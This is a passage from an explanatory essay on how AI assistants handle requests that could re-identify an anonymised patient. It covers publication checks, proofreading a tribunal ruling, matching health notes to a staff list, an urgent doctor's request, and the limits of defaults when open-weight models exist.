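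Researchers who measure re-identification also need models that will attempt it. Anthropic exempts authorised security research from its section on surveillance, as long as nobody uses it for a banned purpose. These researchers can often work with invented people or volunteers, and a developer can give them separate access, so their work doesn't require a public chat assistant that names patients for anyone who asks.

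### "Is this file safe to publish?"

This user is asking about identifiability, so the model should go through the letter in detail, as an attacker would. It can point out each clue without stating what the clue reveals.

| Clue in the letter | Useful to the clinic | More than the clinic needs |
|---|---|---|
| A dialect word for pain | "This word may show which region she comes from" | The region |
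| The ferry accident in 2019 | "A newspaper probably reported this" | The names of the dead |
| The island's only secondary school | "The school may list its staff online" | The name of the school or the teacher |

The list of clues in the middle column seems, on balance, to help the clinic much more than it would help an attacker pretending to be the clinic. Such an attacker could use the clues as leads, and might otherwise have missed some, such as the dialect word. But most of them are obvious to anyone who reads the letter with a name in mind, which a busy clerk at the clinic may never have done.

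The model should not reply that the file is safe, because it doesn't know what the neighbours know. It could reply that it found nothing a stranger could easily search for, but that people who know the patient might still recognise her.

A live web search would be a stronger test, but it would also send the clues to a search company and might return her name. A clinic that wants this test can arrange it in a controlled setting and have the agent report which details led to a match without saying who it found.

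Sometimes the user hasn't asked about privacy. Suppose a tribunal clerk asks the model to proofread the ruling on Patient A's compensation claim, which goes online this afternoon. The clerk thinks the ruling is anonymous because it calls Patient A "Claimant 7". If the model only proofreads the ruling and doesn't mention the details that could identify her, the tribunal will publish them and won't be able to take them back.

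Both developers' documents support speaking up here. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to analyse customer feedback and post a summary on a public blog. In the approved reply, the model warns that publication could expose individual customers' responses and offers to show the user a draft first. Askell and colleagues want Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one the user asked about, though not necessarily to fix them. Similarly, the model should proofread the ruling and flag the accident, but leave it in. The tribunal may need it to explain the award, and a clerk who asked for a proofread won't expect facts to be missing.

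### "Match these notes to the staff list"

The objection that the user already has the data is strongest for the school's office manager, who has both the occupational health report and the staff list. But neither file on its own shows which teacher is Patient A, and the occupational health service may have left out her name so that whoever arranges cover wouldn't learn her diagnosis.

The best answer is to decline the match and help with the task the manager wanted it for. If the manager needs to arrange cover, the dates of absence and the timetable are enough. If the manager needs to file the report, the service that wrote it can tell the school whose it is. That takes one phone call and avoids misfiling the report in Ms Holm's folder.

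A match could also affect her job. Anthropic treats recommendations about a worker's shifts, pay or discipline as high-risk. It requires that a qualified person review them and that the worker know AI played a part. If a manager secretly matched the files and then asked Claude whether to cut her hours, the manager would have trouble telling her about Claude's part without also revealing the match.

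Matching records is ordinary work in other settings. When a hospital merges two of its own patient lists, somebody has to decide which rows belong to the same person, and a model that refused to help could leave a patient with an incomplete medical history. Nobody removed names from those lists to keep them from the hospital. So a model can reasonably match files that both contain names or a shared patient number, but it should be much more reluctant when somebody has replaced names with placeholders to keep them from the user.

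The fraud check in Ko and colleagues' experiment is harder to judge. The reviewers had posted without their names, but the shop had a plausible reason to suspect one of its customers. A company with a legal basis for such checks could set up a system for them, with a named person responsible for the results. That seems better than having a general chat assistant run them for anyone who mentions fraud.

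### "I'm her doctor and I have to reach her tonight"

Suppose a hospital doctor receives a referral from which software has mistakenly removed the patient's name, along with a test result that needs action within hours. Contextual integrity favours telling the doctor who the patient is, because the clinic collected the information so that doctors could treat her, and a doctor treating her should know who she is. But the model can't check that the user is a doctor, and its guess about the patient's identity may be wrong.

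It should help the doctor to reach somebody who knows the answer. That could be the clinic's out-of-hours line, the hospital's records office or the laboratory that ran the test. The model can look up their numbers, since this means searching for an organisation and not for the patient, and it can draft the message:

> Urgent: please identify "Patient A" in your referral of 3 March. A test result needs action tonight. Call me on this number as soon as you get this.

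This is probably also the quickest way to reach the right person. If the model guesses wrong and the doctor rings Ms Lund, she hears about a disease she doesn't have and might stop taking a medicine she needs. Meanwhile, the doctor may believe that Patient A has been warned when they haven't.

OpenAI's rules on privacy and on preventing imminent harm both have the top level of authority, and a model should default to inaction when two rules at that level conflict. Read literally, this default means withholding the name, but it wouldn't stop the model from finding the phone number or drafting the message.

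The answer changes if the hospital runs the model inside its own records system. The doctor has logged in, the system records each search, and the model can look up the referral number in the patient index. It then gives the doctor a name that the hospital has on file instead of working one out from a ferry accident.

The hardest case is an emergency in which a doctor needs a patient's name and can't reach anyone who has it. The patient might die if the model refuses to guess, which is the best argument for an exception. But if a public chat assistant named patients for doctors in an emergency, people would soon find out, and anyone who wanted a name would claim to be a doctor in an emergency. The exception would also help only when the model guessed correctly and the doctor couldn't reach a clinic, laboratory or records office in time. This is probably rare enough to justify keeping the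 rule, though that is a judgement, since nobody has measured how often it happens.

### Models that don't follow the default

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without these rules. In the AgentDoxx tests, such models did about as well as the best closed ones. Anthropic monitors how people use Claude and can suspend their accounts, but no company can do that for a model on somebody's own computer.

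So the default won't stop a determined attacker, but many of the people who might expose Patient A aren't determined. They include an office manager with two files open, a colleague with an idle question, and a clerk who doesn't realise that a ruling is identifiable. They will probably use whatever assistant is already on their computer, so its default behaviour matters a good deal. A clinic deciding whether to release her letter has to plan for determined attackers too, and should assume that some of them will have a model that will identify her.
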